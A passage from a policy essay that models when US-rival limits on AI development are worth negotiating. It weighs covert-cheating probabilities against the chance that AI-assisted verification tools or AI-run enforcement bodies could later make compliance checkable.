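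Even a limit on development could be worth signing without verification in one case, when *C* is higher than *N* by more than K/p. Negotiating is then worthwhile even if cheating is certain. Someone who fears losing control of AI more than losing to a rival might believe *C* is that much higher, because a hidden project with few chips should take longer to build a dangerous system than companies racing in the open. With the pessimist's other values, *C* would have to be above 0.3. That seems optimistic if the covert project is less careful than the companies it replaces, because the extra years would help only if safety researchers used them and the cheater adopted their results.

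### Whether AI could reopen the window

Even if covert AI development becomes easy, verification might later become possible again, as it did for underground nuclear tests when seismology improved. AI itself could help. Forethought suggests that AI systems could check compliance without passing on damaging secrets, or enforce a deal's terms even against the government that built them. The two countries could also create an AI-controlled enforcement body that neither could capture. In the *AI 2040* story, reliable lie detectors make cheating much harder because officials who plan to cheat need an excuse to refuse the test.

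With the pessimist's values, a tool that reduced *c* from 85% to 60% would make talks worthwhile again. The optimist would need it below 10%. But a tool could achieve either reduction only if covert projects still left traces to detect. Better analysis of power and sales records wouldn't reveal a project that needed only a few ordinary computers.

Cheaters could also use AI to disguise a training run, design more efficient methods or look for weaknesses in the inspectors' equipment. Inspectors would still have to manufacture and install their devices, which takes time even if AI designs them in a day. Forethought acknowledges that one state may be unable to verify what another's commitment system really does, and that leaders might find the idea too strange. It is still more hopeful than not that some combination of these methods would work.

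Better verification tools would also have to be ready while both countries still wanted an agreement. If one country already had a decisive lead, it would no longer need an agreement and would gain little from proving that it complied with one.

Counting on new verification tools is therefore a poor reason to delay. Suppose *c* is 20% today and will be 85% in three years, but AI-assisted verification has a one in four chance of reducing it to 30% instead. If negotiating has no downsides, the pessimist should prefer to wait only if a deal would be at least about four times as likely in three years as it is today. Governments could instead sign an agreement that they can verify now and that allows inspectors to adopt better tools later.
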